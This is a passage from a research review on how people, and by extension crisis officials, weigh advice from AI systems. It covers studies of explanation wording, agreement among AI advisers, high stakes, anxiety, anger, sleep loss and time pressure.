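In the first experiment, people read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o had written for their answers to exam and trivia questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' own probabilities ranged widely, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. On the exam questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

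People were also poor at spotting which answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities gave 75 to 78%, and people's ratings gave 59 to 60%. The explanations left out most of the useful information in the probabilities about which answers to doubt.

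In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever probability the model gave the answer. For all three models, people were more confident in the answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An official who reads a page of fluent analysis may therefore feel surer of its conclusion than after reading the conclusion alone, without having better grounds.

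Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probability. People's confidence tracked accuracy better, which helped them see which answers to doubt. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to answer without help and so still depended on the model. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

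These models are now far behind the best available, so the gap between a model's probabilities and the confidence its wording conveys may have changed. The effects of wording and length on readers probably depend less on the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

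Presentation can also change how often people follow advice without improving their ability to judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With the more persuasive of two presentations, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice rather than 67.8%, but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice rather than 43.8%. The more persuasive presentation led to better decisions overall because the system was usually right. If these rates stayed the same, it would lead to worse decisions once the system was right less than about 47% of the time, which could happen on unfamiliar questions.

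Sources attached to an answer can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can increase trust in an answer even when they barely support it.

People who are surer of their own answer take less advice from AI systems, as they do from human advisers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions with AI help. On the 206 trials where their first answer differed from the system's, they switched to the system's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least sure of their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had been most sure. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, but the gap is much wider than Wang and Du's coin-counting results would suggest. Participants had to choose one of the two answers rather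 than compromise between them.

### When several AI advisers agree

An official can consult several AI systems almost as easily as one, and if they all give the same answer, it may look certain even if no single system gives it with high confidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 online workers. Each worker made 50 yes-or-no predictions of one type: whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

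Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. In the table, the switching rate is the share of cases in which participants gave up an answer that differed from the advisers' majority.

| Advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54% | 33% | 43% |
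| Three, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

It makes sense to follow a unanimous panel more readily than a single adviser if the advisers make their mistakes independently. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right about 93% of the time when they all agree, and five are right about 99% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a four-to-one majority is as reliable as three advisers who agree, and a three-to-two majority is as reliable as one adviser.

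Participants didn't follow this arithmetic. They switched less for a four-to-one majority than for a unanimous panel of three, and less for a three-to-two majority than for a single adviser. These comparisons are rough because different people saw different panel sizes, but participants appear to have reacted to a single dissenter more strongly than was warranted.

The arithmetic doesn't fully apply to these advisers, because they all learned from the same 500 cases and so probably shared some errors. When a unanimous panel of three was wrong, participants who had first answered correctly kept their answer only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. With a split panel, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. Unanimous advice also raised people's confidence, while split panels of three lowered it. People misled by a unanimous panel are therefore likely to be more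 confident in the wrong answer than they were in the right one.

Panels still helped on average, because unanimous advice was usually correct. When predicting income, participants with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Dating predictions also improved, but predictions of reoffending did not improve reliably, and five advisers were no better than three on any task.

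Tsuchiya and Baba think that participants treated agreement partly as evidence and partly as social pressure. The case for social pressure is weak. Participants who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent than themselves, switched more often in some conditions, but only 3 of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. When the researchers gave the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, switching rates barely changed. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but others described the majority as a vote that was probably right.

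If people treat agreement as evidence, agreement between advisers who aren't independent can mislead officials. Five AI agents that run on the same model and read the same intelligence reports will agree far more often than five separate analysts. If the agents were exact copies and each was right 70% of the time, they would always agree but still be right only 70% of the time. An official who thought they were independent would take their shared answer as almost certainly right. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could also create an artificial majority on purpose, since copying an AI agent is much easier than recruiting another human adviser.

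A dissenting adviser made participants more likely to keep a correct answer, but some found the disagreement confusing, even without a deadline. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest having AI advisers debate first and then presenting the consensus or a summary of the arguments, which would be quicker to read. They add that filtering out too much disagreement could increase overreliance. An official in a hurry might well prefer a single merged answer and so never see the dissent.

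## High stakes, fear and lack of sleep

In a crisis, officials also have a lot to lose, may be frightened or angry, and may not have slept. Researchers have studied these conditions separately, with mixed results. Television contestants playing for a large prize gave advice more weight than people usually do in laboratories. Anxious people and people who had missed a night's sleep gave it more weight than calm and rested people did. Angry people gave it less, and small payments for accuracy made people ask an AI system for advice less often. Nearly all the participants were students, online volunteers or other members of the public, and the findings on anxiety and anger rest largely on data that can't be checked.

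### A month's salary on television

The best evidence on high stakes comes from *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a game show on Norwegian public television. One contestant plays against the viewers, who answer through an app. Hardly anyone could know the answers to the questions, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. The contestant wins a round by coming closer to the truth than the viewers' average. The sums grow with each round, and the last round decides whether the contestant keeps the money. On average, about 46,000 kroner was at stake in that round, roughly a month's salary in Norway.

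The show works much like a judge-advisor experiment. Contestants have 30 seconds to give a first estimate, and can then ask for advice before giving a final one. They can use each of three sources of advice once: a few friends or relatives in the studio, a few celebrities in the studio, and the average answer of viewers from their hometown. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analyses five seasons, in which 49 contestants took advice on 147 questions.

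Contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.64), compared with 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. Contestants adopted the advice outright 22% of the time and rejected it completely 12% of the time. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik use for comparison, people adopted it 2 to 13% of the time and rejected it 25 to 60% of the time.

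Whether 0.58 was too much weight to give the advice hardly mattered for accuracy. With every question put on a scale from 0 to 100, contestants and their advisers typically missed by about the same amount, 20 to 22 points. They also erred in the same direction on 117 of the 147 questions, so combining their estimates cancelled few errors. Contestants missed by an average of 22 points. Løhre and Halkjelsvik calculated that they would have missed by 22 if they had ignored all the advice, 22 if they had adopted all of it, and 21 if they had always averaged it with their own estimates.

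Evidence from the show is mixed on whether high stakes make people take more advice. Contestants saved their advice for the rounds with the most money. In the last four seasons, nobody asked for any in the first round, while 85% did in each of the last two rounds, although the questions were no harder by then. But saving a limited number of helpers for the end is sensible in any game of this kind. Once contestants had the advice, the amount at stake in the final round was unrelated to how much weight they gave it (a correlation of 0.001), though that analysis included only 39 contestants and could have missed a moderate relationship.

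The contestants were also unusual, because they had applied to be on television and the producers chose them mainly for how much they would enjoy it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik think they were probably more extraverted and open to new experiences than most Norwegians. Such people might take more advice in any setting, but nobody has tested the contestants on an ordinary laboratory task.

The choice of advisers could matter too. Contestants chose their own friends and relatives, and the producers chose celebrities who were good at expressing themselves. Neither group had special expertise, but they usually explained their estimates. That should reduce discounting if Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it. Ignoring someone in the same room may also feel rude. Neither would explain why contestants gave a weight of 0.61 to the hometown average, which came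 without reasons or a visible adviser. They gave celebrities' advice a weight of 0.63 and friends' and relatives' advice 0.53, and the differences could be due to chance.

Contestants had other reasons to move towards the hometown average. It combined many people's estimates, and it resembled the number they had to beat, matching it exactly 16 out of 49 times. Contestants may therefore have used it partly to guess what their opponents had answered.

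The weight contestants gave to advice was 0.54 in the first five rounds, when they could choose whether to ask for it, and 0.59 in the last two, when most had to use their remaining advice or lose it. People may follow advice more when they have asked for it, but if that explained the result, the weight should have been highest in the early rounds.

The effect of being watched is harder to rule out, because every contestant played in front of hundreds of thousands of viewers. Løhre and Halkjelsvik suggest that adopting someone else's number lets a contestant share the blame for a wrong answer. An official who expects an inquiry might follow an AI system's advice for the same reason, or avoid it because "the computer told me to" would sound like a poor excuse.

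People also give advice high weight when there is no audience or jackpot. In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* (Leon, Weidemann and colleagues, 2024), 156 Australians estimated online how many coins were in a jar. The average weight of advice in each of the three age groups was between 0.62 and 0.67. The advice was always within 5% of the right number, and although participants didn't know this, they may have sensed it. So high stakes aren't needed to explain a weight of 0.58.

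Løhre and Halkjelsvik also describe a study by Pálfi and colleagues, one of the few in this area with professionals as judges. General practitioners estimated the probability that a patient had cancer, then saw a tested risk algorithm's estimate and gave it a weight of 0.54. The patients were fictional, so nothing was at stake, but the result suggests that professionals can give a machine's advice substantial weight on a serious question in their own field.

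### Being paid to admit ignorance

Contestants on the show had to give an answer, but an official can often say that the evidence doesn't yet support a conclusion, and in a crisis that may be the most useful thing to say. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI system makes people less likely to say they don't know.

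In five experiments, 3,132 online participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first two experiments, which offered no payment for accuracy, people without AI withheld an answer on 36% and 44% of questions, while people who could consult the model withheld one on 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people withheld an answer in these experiments.

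| Experiment | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Payment rule repeated at each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Rule repeated, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Payments that the researchers explained only once made no reliable difference to how often people withheld an answer. With reminders, payments increased withholding among people with AI advice by about six percentage points, but left it far below the level among people without AI. Payments also reduced the average number of requests for advice, out of a possible six, from 5.4 to 4.9 in the first of these experiments and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the second.

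Payments raised accuracy among people with AI advice from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the 27–33% achieved without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere. If payments had mainly sent people to a search engine, accuracy should also have risen among those without AI, but it did in only one of the three experiments. It seems more likely that people with money at stake relied more on their own knowledge.

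People with both AI advice and payments still did badly. Declining a question cost nothing, so answering made money on average only when a person had a better than even chance of being right. In the second of these experiments, people with AI advice and payments got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question. People with payments but no AI advice got only 32% wrong and lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI advice were not held back by low confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one experiment, where people with payments rated theirs at 74 out of 100 if they had AI advice and 38 if they did not.

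The behavior in these results is close to dependence. Many people who would otherwise have said they didn't know gave an answer because the model supplied one. Payments reduced this effect only slightly, but the stake was just 10 cents, and nobody knows what a large one would do.

The experiments also show this effect only for bad advice. More capable models often got most of these questions right, though they all failed on the hardest ones. When a system is usually right, answering with its help is often better than declining to answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would withhold answers as rarely with such a system.

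Stakes seem to have had opposite effects in the two settings, since game-show contestants asked for advice more often when more money was at stake. The difference may come from how much advice was available. Contestants had three chances to ask and saved them for the rounds that mattered most. Film participants could ask every time for free, and most did, so the main way to be more careful was to ask less. An official who can consult an AI system at any time is more like the film participants. The difference may also come from the amount of money, or from the contestants' advisers being people.

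### Anxiety and anger

Wang and Du found that people take more advice when they are less confident in themselves and when they trust the adviser more. Fear might make officials less confident in their own judgment, while anger might make them trust other people's judgment less.

Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer reported eight experiments on anxiety in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012). Anxious people were more likely than people in a neutral state to seek advice and rely on it, but other negative emotions did not have the same effect. Anxiety lowered people's confidence in themselves, which made them rely more on advice. It also impaired their thinking, but that did not explain the greater reliance. Anxious people failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one.

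If these results are right, they suggest that an anxious official would move towards whatever advice is on offer, good or bad. But the evidence has the same weakness as Gino and Moore's study of difficulty. On Many Co-Authors, the site that carries Moore's statement, Brooks and Schweitzer both report that Gino was involved in collecting data for at least five of the eight experiments, including those on the basic effect, other negative emotions and self-confidence. Neither co-author has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. This doesn't show that the findings are false, but they deserve little weight until independent researchers replicate them.

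Experiments on anger have the same problem. Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, had participants, nearly all of them students, guess the weights of three people in photographs. They then watched a film clip and wrote for about five minutes. One clip showed a man being treated unfairly, to make them angry, another showed a man receiving an unexpected favour, to make them grateful, and a third showed fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Finally, they saw the photographs again with another participant's supposed estimates. In the second experiment, they also rated their trust in this person from 1 to 7 before seeing the estimates.

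| Emotion | Weight of advice, first experiment (109 people) | Weight of advice, second experiment (107 people) | Trust in the adviser, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.39 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.67 |

The advice was never more than 10 pounds out, while the students' first guesses missed by more than 20 on average, so the students should have given the advice a weight above 0.9. Even the grateful students gave it too little weight, and anger made this mistake worse. Gino and Schweitzer concluded that emotions affected advice-taking by changing trust in the adviser. According to Schweitzer's entry on Many Co-Authors, Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, and Schweitzer never had the raw data.

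Another research project, described in *Emotions in advice taking* (2014), supports part of the pattern. The paper describes five experiments on anger, shame, gratitude and pride, and proposes that an emotion's effect depends on whether it is pleasant and whether it concerns oneself or other people. The blog post *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation*, which appears to summarise the same experiments, reports that people accepted more advice when they felt gratitude rather than anger, and shame rather than pride. On this account, people become less open to advice when they feel bad about others and more open when they feel bad about themselves.

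That would make it hard to predict how officials will take advice in a crisis. An official who blames a rival government for an attack may be angry, one who failed to foresee it may be ashamed, and the same official may feel both. It is also unclear whether anger would lower trust in an AI system as it does in a person. Gino and Schweitzer measured trust partly by asking whether the adviser would repay a $40 loan or turn up for coffee, and neither question makes sense for software.

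Gino and Schweitzer used a film clip unrelated to the task to induce emotions in their experiments. They chose unrelated emotions as a cautious test, and expected anger or gratitude about the decision itself to have a stronger effect. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

In their online study, Leon and colleagues found that the weight people gave advice overall was not significantly related to their depressive symptoms or their confidence in their own estimates. People who thought the advice was more accurate gave it more weight. The study measured existing differences between people rather than making anyone anxious, so it doesn't directly contradict the anxiety experiments.

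### A night without sleep

The evidence on fatigue doesn't depend on Gino's data. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) was prompted partly by European Union summits on Greece's debts, where politicians made major decisions after little or no sleep. The researchers randomly assigned 96 students either to stay awake for 24 hours under supervision or to sleep normally. For each of 30 pairs of European cities, the students then estimated the flight distance, saw an adviser's estimate and revised their own, with no time limit.

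Each student had two advisers. The researchers told the students that one adviser had ranked 7th of 100 earlier participants for accuracy and the other 52nd, and reminded them on each question which one was advising them. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average and the mediocre adviser's by 55%. The students' own first estimates were off by 46% if they had slept and 52% if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

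Students who had not slept gave advice an average weight of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for those who had. The table shows the weight students gave each of the two advisers and the weight each adviser deserved. The deserved weights are rough estimates, calculated by using these average errors as standard deviations in the deserved-weight formula.

| Adviser | Weight given, rested | Weight given, no sleep | Deserved weight, rested | Deserved weight, no sleep |
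|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Lack of sleep clearly increased the weight students gave to the mediocre adviser's estimates. The increase for the better adviser was half as large and could be due to chance. Tired students therefore distinguished less sharply between the two advisers, even though they knew which was better. By the rough calculation, they still gave both advisers less weight than they deserved, so lack of sleep reduced discounting in this experiment without making students too dependent on advice.

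Taking more advice helped only when the adviser was good. With the better adviser, tired students cut their average error by 27 percentage points and rested students by 20, and both groups ended with an average error of about 23%. With the mediocre adviser, tired students improved by 5 points and rested students by 8. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that tired students gained from giving the advice more weight.

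One reason may be that the formula Häusser and colleagues used, like Sah and colleagues' measure, counts moves away from the advice as moves towards it. If tired students revised more carelessly, some of their apparent advice-taking could have been random changes, which would not have made their final estimates more accurate.

Häusser and colleagues did not measure confidence, so they could not say why tired students moved further toward the advice. They point to earlier research in which people without sleep noticed that they were performing worse and became less confident, which would make taking more advice reasonable. They also suggest that tiredness weakens self-control and makes people easier to influence. An official who had lost confidence would still have reason to prefer a reliable AI system to an unreliable one, but an official with weakened self-control might follow either.

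Officials would usually have a harder task than these students, because nobody shows them an AI system's accuracy rank beside each answer. But the experiment may exaggerate how much a sleepless night would affect officials, because the students had no caffeine and the researchers excluded anyone who regularly worked late, as many members of a crisis team do.

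## Direct tests of time pressure

In a crisis, an official may have an hour for a question that would normally take a week, while an AI adviser can answer it in seconds. The deadline could push the official towards the adviser's answer, or it could lead them to keep their first view rather than spend time on advice.

Few experiments directly test how time pressure affects advice-taking by giving people the same task and the same kind of advice with more or less time. In the clearest test, pathologists moved slightly further towards an AI system's estimates when they had ten seconds per image than when they had more time. Other tests found no change, or a change that depended on the adviser, and two of those tests are student theses.

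### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. All but three were qualified pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye, because counting cells takes too long, and they often disagree. The genetic tests that guide cancer treatment need a sample with enough tumour in it. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

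Participants first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI system's estimate and the cells it had detected. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI system was a working image-recognition model, so its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often well off on the others, as happens when a model is given images unlike those it was trained on.

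The countdown made the task harder. Working alone, participants missed the true figure by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the limit and 15.3 with it. With the AI system's help, they missed by 11.7 and 12.2, respectively. The help seems to have offset most of the error the deadline added, although the test for a larger benefit under time pressure was far from significant.

Rosbach and colleagues did not measure reliance with the standard weight of advice. They used a related formula:

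reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This equals the weight of advice when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Otherwise the two differ, because the formula counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it, as do the measures in the sleep and confidence experiments.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. A paired test, which compares each participant's results in the two conditions, gave p = 0.017, so a gap this large would be unlikely if time pressure made no difference. With 28 participants, though, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 0.01 to 0.11. A second analysis predicted each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI system's. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI system's estimate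 rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.55. It appears to use the same 560 estimates, so it does not count as a second confirmation.

A rise of 0.06 in the weight given to the AI system's advice is small in practice. If a pathologist and the AI system are 20 percentage points apart, it moves the final answer by 1.2 points, which matters mainly near a cut-off. Rosbach and colleagues took 25% tumour cells as the minimum for one kind of genetic test. If a pathologist first says 20% and the AI system says 30%, a weight of 0.48 gives 24.8% and a weight of 0.54 gives 25.4%, so the sample would pass only under time pressure. If the pathologist first said 10%, it would fail either way. Officials often have cut-offs too, such as how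 likely an attack must look before they raise an alert, and a shift of this size would change their decision only in close cases.

### Was the extra reliance a mistake?

The pathologists may have increased their reliance on the AI system by about as much as their own loss of accuracy warranted. Time pressure made their own estimates worse but did not affect the system's. It is plausible that the system was as accurate as the pathologists were without a time limit, because its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's unaided one in 297 cases and further away in 234. On that assumption, a rough calculation using average errors in place of standard deviations gives the system a deserved weight of 0.50 without the limit and 0.56 with it. That increase of 0.06 is about the same as the observed one.

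The two-week gap between rounds also makes it doubtful that the figure of 0.54 measures reliance at all. In the usual judge-advisor experiment, judges see their first answer again when they revise it. The pathologists instead judged each image afresh, and would have changed many of their answers even without an AI system. If a pathologist ignored the system completely, and both of the pathologist's estimates and the system's were equally accurate, with independent errors, the second estimate would on average be as close to the system's as to the first. The formula would then give this pathologist a reliance of 0.5.

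Real pathologists have stable habits, so their two estimates probably resemble each other more than that, and the score for ignoring the system would be lower, though still above zero. It would rise if a deadline made people's estimates more erratic. The published averages are not enough to tell how much of the 0.06 arose this way. Participants almost certainly used the AI system, since their errors fell when they had it, but a second unaided round would have shown how much their answers changed without it.

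Participants did not follow wrong advice more often under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which a participant first placed an image on the correct side of the 25% cut-off, then switched to the wrong side after the AI system placed it there. They found 38 in 560 estimates, or 7%, with 19 in each time condition. The 560 include all the images on which the system was right, so participants must have followed more than 7% of its wrong advice. In another 29 cases, the system led participants from the wrong side of the cut-off to the correct one.

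When participants went wrong in this way, their errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. That conclusion is weak because the difference could easily be due to chance. Each average comes from 19 cases with a wide spread, and a rough calculation puts the gap at only about 1.3 times its standard error.

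Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. The difference between the least and most experienced was therefore about three times the effect of the time limit, although only two participants were in the lowest band. An official new to a post might rely on an AI system more than an experienced official who is short of time.

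Participants who had been more confident when working alone relied on the AI system slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. But participants who were more confident in the second round relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people align with the system because they feel reassured by it. The causation could also run the other way, because participants rated their confidence after submitting each estimate and may have felt more confident when their answer was close to the AI system's.

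In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, average confidence in the round with AI help was almost the same without the time limit (3.65) as with it (3.63). This gives little support to the idea that a deadline increases reliance by making people doubt themselves, which is how Gino and Moore explained the effect of hard tasks. The deadline could still have made participants doubt themselves, if the system's estimate reassured them before they rated their confidence.

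### Tests that found no rise, or only a partial one

Cingl (2013), in *Does Herd Behaviour Arise Easier Under Time Pressure?*, tested whether people copy each other more when they are short of time. Ninety people in Prague, most of them students, counted the zeros in tables of 400 ones and zeros. After entering a count, participants could look at the counts of those who had already finished and then revise their own. A single limit of 150, 130 or 100 seconds covered both the counting and the revision. Cingl included the counting in the limit because people with plenty of time would count precisely and have no reason to consult anyone.

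Participants who looked at the others' counts changed their own 42% of the time. Under the tightest limit, fewer people looked, but those who did were more likely to change their answer. The difference between the three limits was not statistically significant (p = 0.576), and Cingl concluded that time pressure had no general effect on copying.

However, the experiment was too imprecise to rule one out. After adjusting for other factors, Cingl estimated that the odds of changing an answer were about 2.5 times as high under the tightest limit as under the loosest, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 11 times. One of those factors was the time participants spent looking at the others' answers, which the limit may itself have affected.

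Cingl also measured heart rates, which averaged 16 beats a minute above resting level during the task. Participants whose heart rate rose more were less likely to change their counts. Cingl warns that a faster heart rate may reflect concentration rather than stress, but the result does not support the idea that pressure simply makes people follow others.

Participants could see only the answers of people faster than themselves, so the benefit of changing an answer depended on the quality of the early ones. In most sessions, over 80% of changes led to a better payment. In one session, however, four participants entered random guesses soon after each task began, and others copied them. Participants in that session made 14 changes for the worse before more careful counters finished and their answers appeared, compared with about three in each of the other sessions. Officials who need an answer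 early in a crisis may have a similar problem if the first assessments come from whoever did the least checking.

Time pressure also made no difference in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The analysis covers 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24 and most of them psychology students. They played a simplified trust game, choosing "in" or "out" after seeing another player's last three moves. On 32 rounds, half of them timed, they also saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT or another participant.

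Participants followed the advice about equally often with and without the timer, and from either source. The estimates are more precise than Cingl's. Voorter reports that participants followed the advice about 41% of the time, and the confidence interval for the timer's effect corresponds to a rate between about 35% and 46%. That interval rules out a large shift but not a small one like the pathologists'.

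The thesis is a weak test for other reasons. Every participant played the timed rounds second, so practice or boredom could have hidden an effect. Voorter had also calculated that the study needed at least 104 participants. With only two options, somebody who ignored the advice and chose at random would match it about half the time. A rate of 41% therefore gives no sign that participants used the advice at all, which makes it hard to test whether a deadline increases their reliance on it.

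Voorter notes that a larger research project, Yang, Li and colleagues' *Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (2025), reached the opposite result. It used questionnaires and behavioural experiments and, according to Voorter, found that time pressure increased people's trust in algorithms and their use of AI advice, while giving them something to memorise at the same time did not. If so, time pressure does more than take up people's attention, and experiments that only distract people are a poor substitute for testing it directly.

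van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, found a partial effect. Seventy-four people judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some believed that the adviser was an AI system and others that it was a human expert. Each participant worked both with sufficient time and under time pressure.

Van Rossum analysed the choices with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up from a starting point until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. Advice can move the starting point closer to one answer. When participants had enough time, poor AI advice moved it closer to the opposite answer, so they leaned against whatever the system recommended. Time pressure reduced this aversion, but it did not make participants use good AI advice more. With human advisers,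 time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good.

Participants who tended to go against the poor AI adviser were making a mistake, because even an adviser who is right 60% of the time does better than a coin toss. The deadline reduced this mistake, but it also narrowed the difference in how participants treated a good AI adviser and a poor one, much as a night without sleep did for the students estimating flight distances. An official who had learned to distrust a weak AI system might distrust it less when rushed. Whether this helped would depend on how well the system performed on the question at hand.

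In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy took the role of drone operators. Of the participants in these experiments, they were the most like crisis officials. In each scenario, they decided whether to attack, weighing enemy forces against the risk to civilians, allies and infrastructure. They had either 15 or 4 seconds, and on some trials an AI system gave a recommendation after they had read the details.

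Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly was not, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Time pressure did not reliably change these rates. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the AI system sometimes gave obviously wrong recommendations. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the system recommended it, but this effect was no larger with 4 seconds than with 15. Subtler errors could have produced a different result, because obvious ones may be the easiest to resist under time pressure.

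Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time and when they used the AI system. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4, and at 75 without the AI system and 69 with it. However, officers in an experiment face no inquiry afterwards.

Research on automated aids outside the judge-advisor tradition is also divided. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people managing uncrewed vehicles caught fewer of an automated system's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and others in which a time limit made people adjust less from an AI system's prediction of students' performance. They also cite Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiment, in which people relied on the aid less under time pressure.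 Salatino and colleagues cite the same experiment to warn about overreliance, because participants accepted many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions can be true, because people can accept a lot of bad advice without accepting more of it when rushed.

### Why the results differ

The tests are too few and too different to average. The table shows how much their time limits varied in length and in what participants had to do before time ran out.

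| Test | Participants | Time available | What participants did in that time | Effect of less time on use of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | No limit or 10 seconds | Estimated alone; two weeks later, estimated with AI advice | Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Cingl | 90, mostly students | 150, 130 or 100 seconds | Counted, looked at others' answers and revised | No reliable change |
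| Voorter (bachelor's thesis) | 71, mostly students | No timer or a timer | Chose with advice on the screen | No reliable change |
| van Rossum (master's thesis) | 74 | Sufficient or short | Judged a pattern with advice | Less aversion to poor AI advice, no more use of good AI advice |
| Salatino and colleagues | 36 cadets and officers | 15 or 4 seconds | Decided whether to attack | No rise in following wrong AI advice |

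How tight a time limit is depends on the task. Ten seconds is short for estimating the share of tumour cells in an image, but long for choosing "in" or "out" in a game. A deadline of several hours could therefore put an official under more pressure than a ten-second countdown puts a pathologist. A better sign of pressure than the number of seconds is whether people without advice do worse under the limit, as the pathologists did. If their own judgment is as good as before, a sensible judge would give the advice no more weight than before. Participants in Cingl's experiment had an average of 44 seconds left when they entered their first counts, so many of them could revise without rushing.

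The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Less time for the first judgment makes that judgment worse, which gives the judge a reason to move towards the advice. Less time for the revision makes the advice harder to weigh, and the easiest course is to keep the first answer. A single time limit on both parts, as in Cingl's experiment, could produce both effects, which would partly cancel. The pathologists could see the AI system's estimate while they judged the image a second time, so for them the easiest course may have been to start from that estimate. The next section covers experiments that vary when people see the advice.

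Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had for a first look and for the final decision. People with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI system's suggestions. The effect of first-look time depended on the task. Participants also tended to stick to their initial responses, which fits the idea that judges who revise in a rush tend to keep their own answer.

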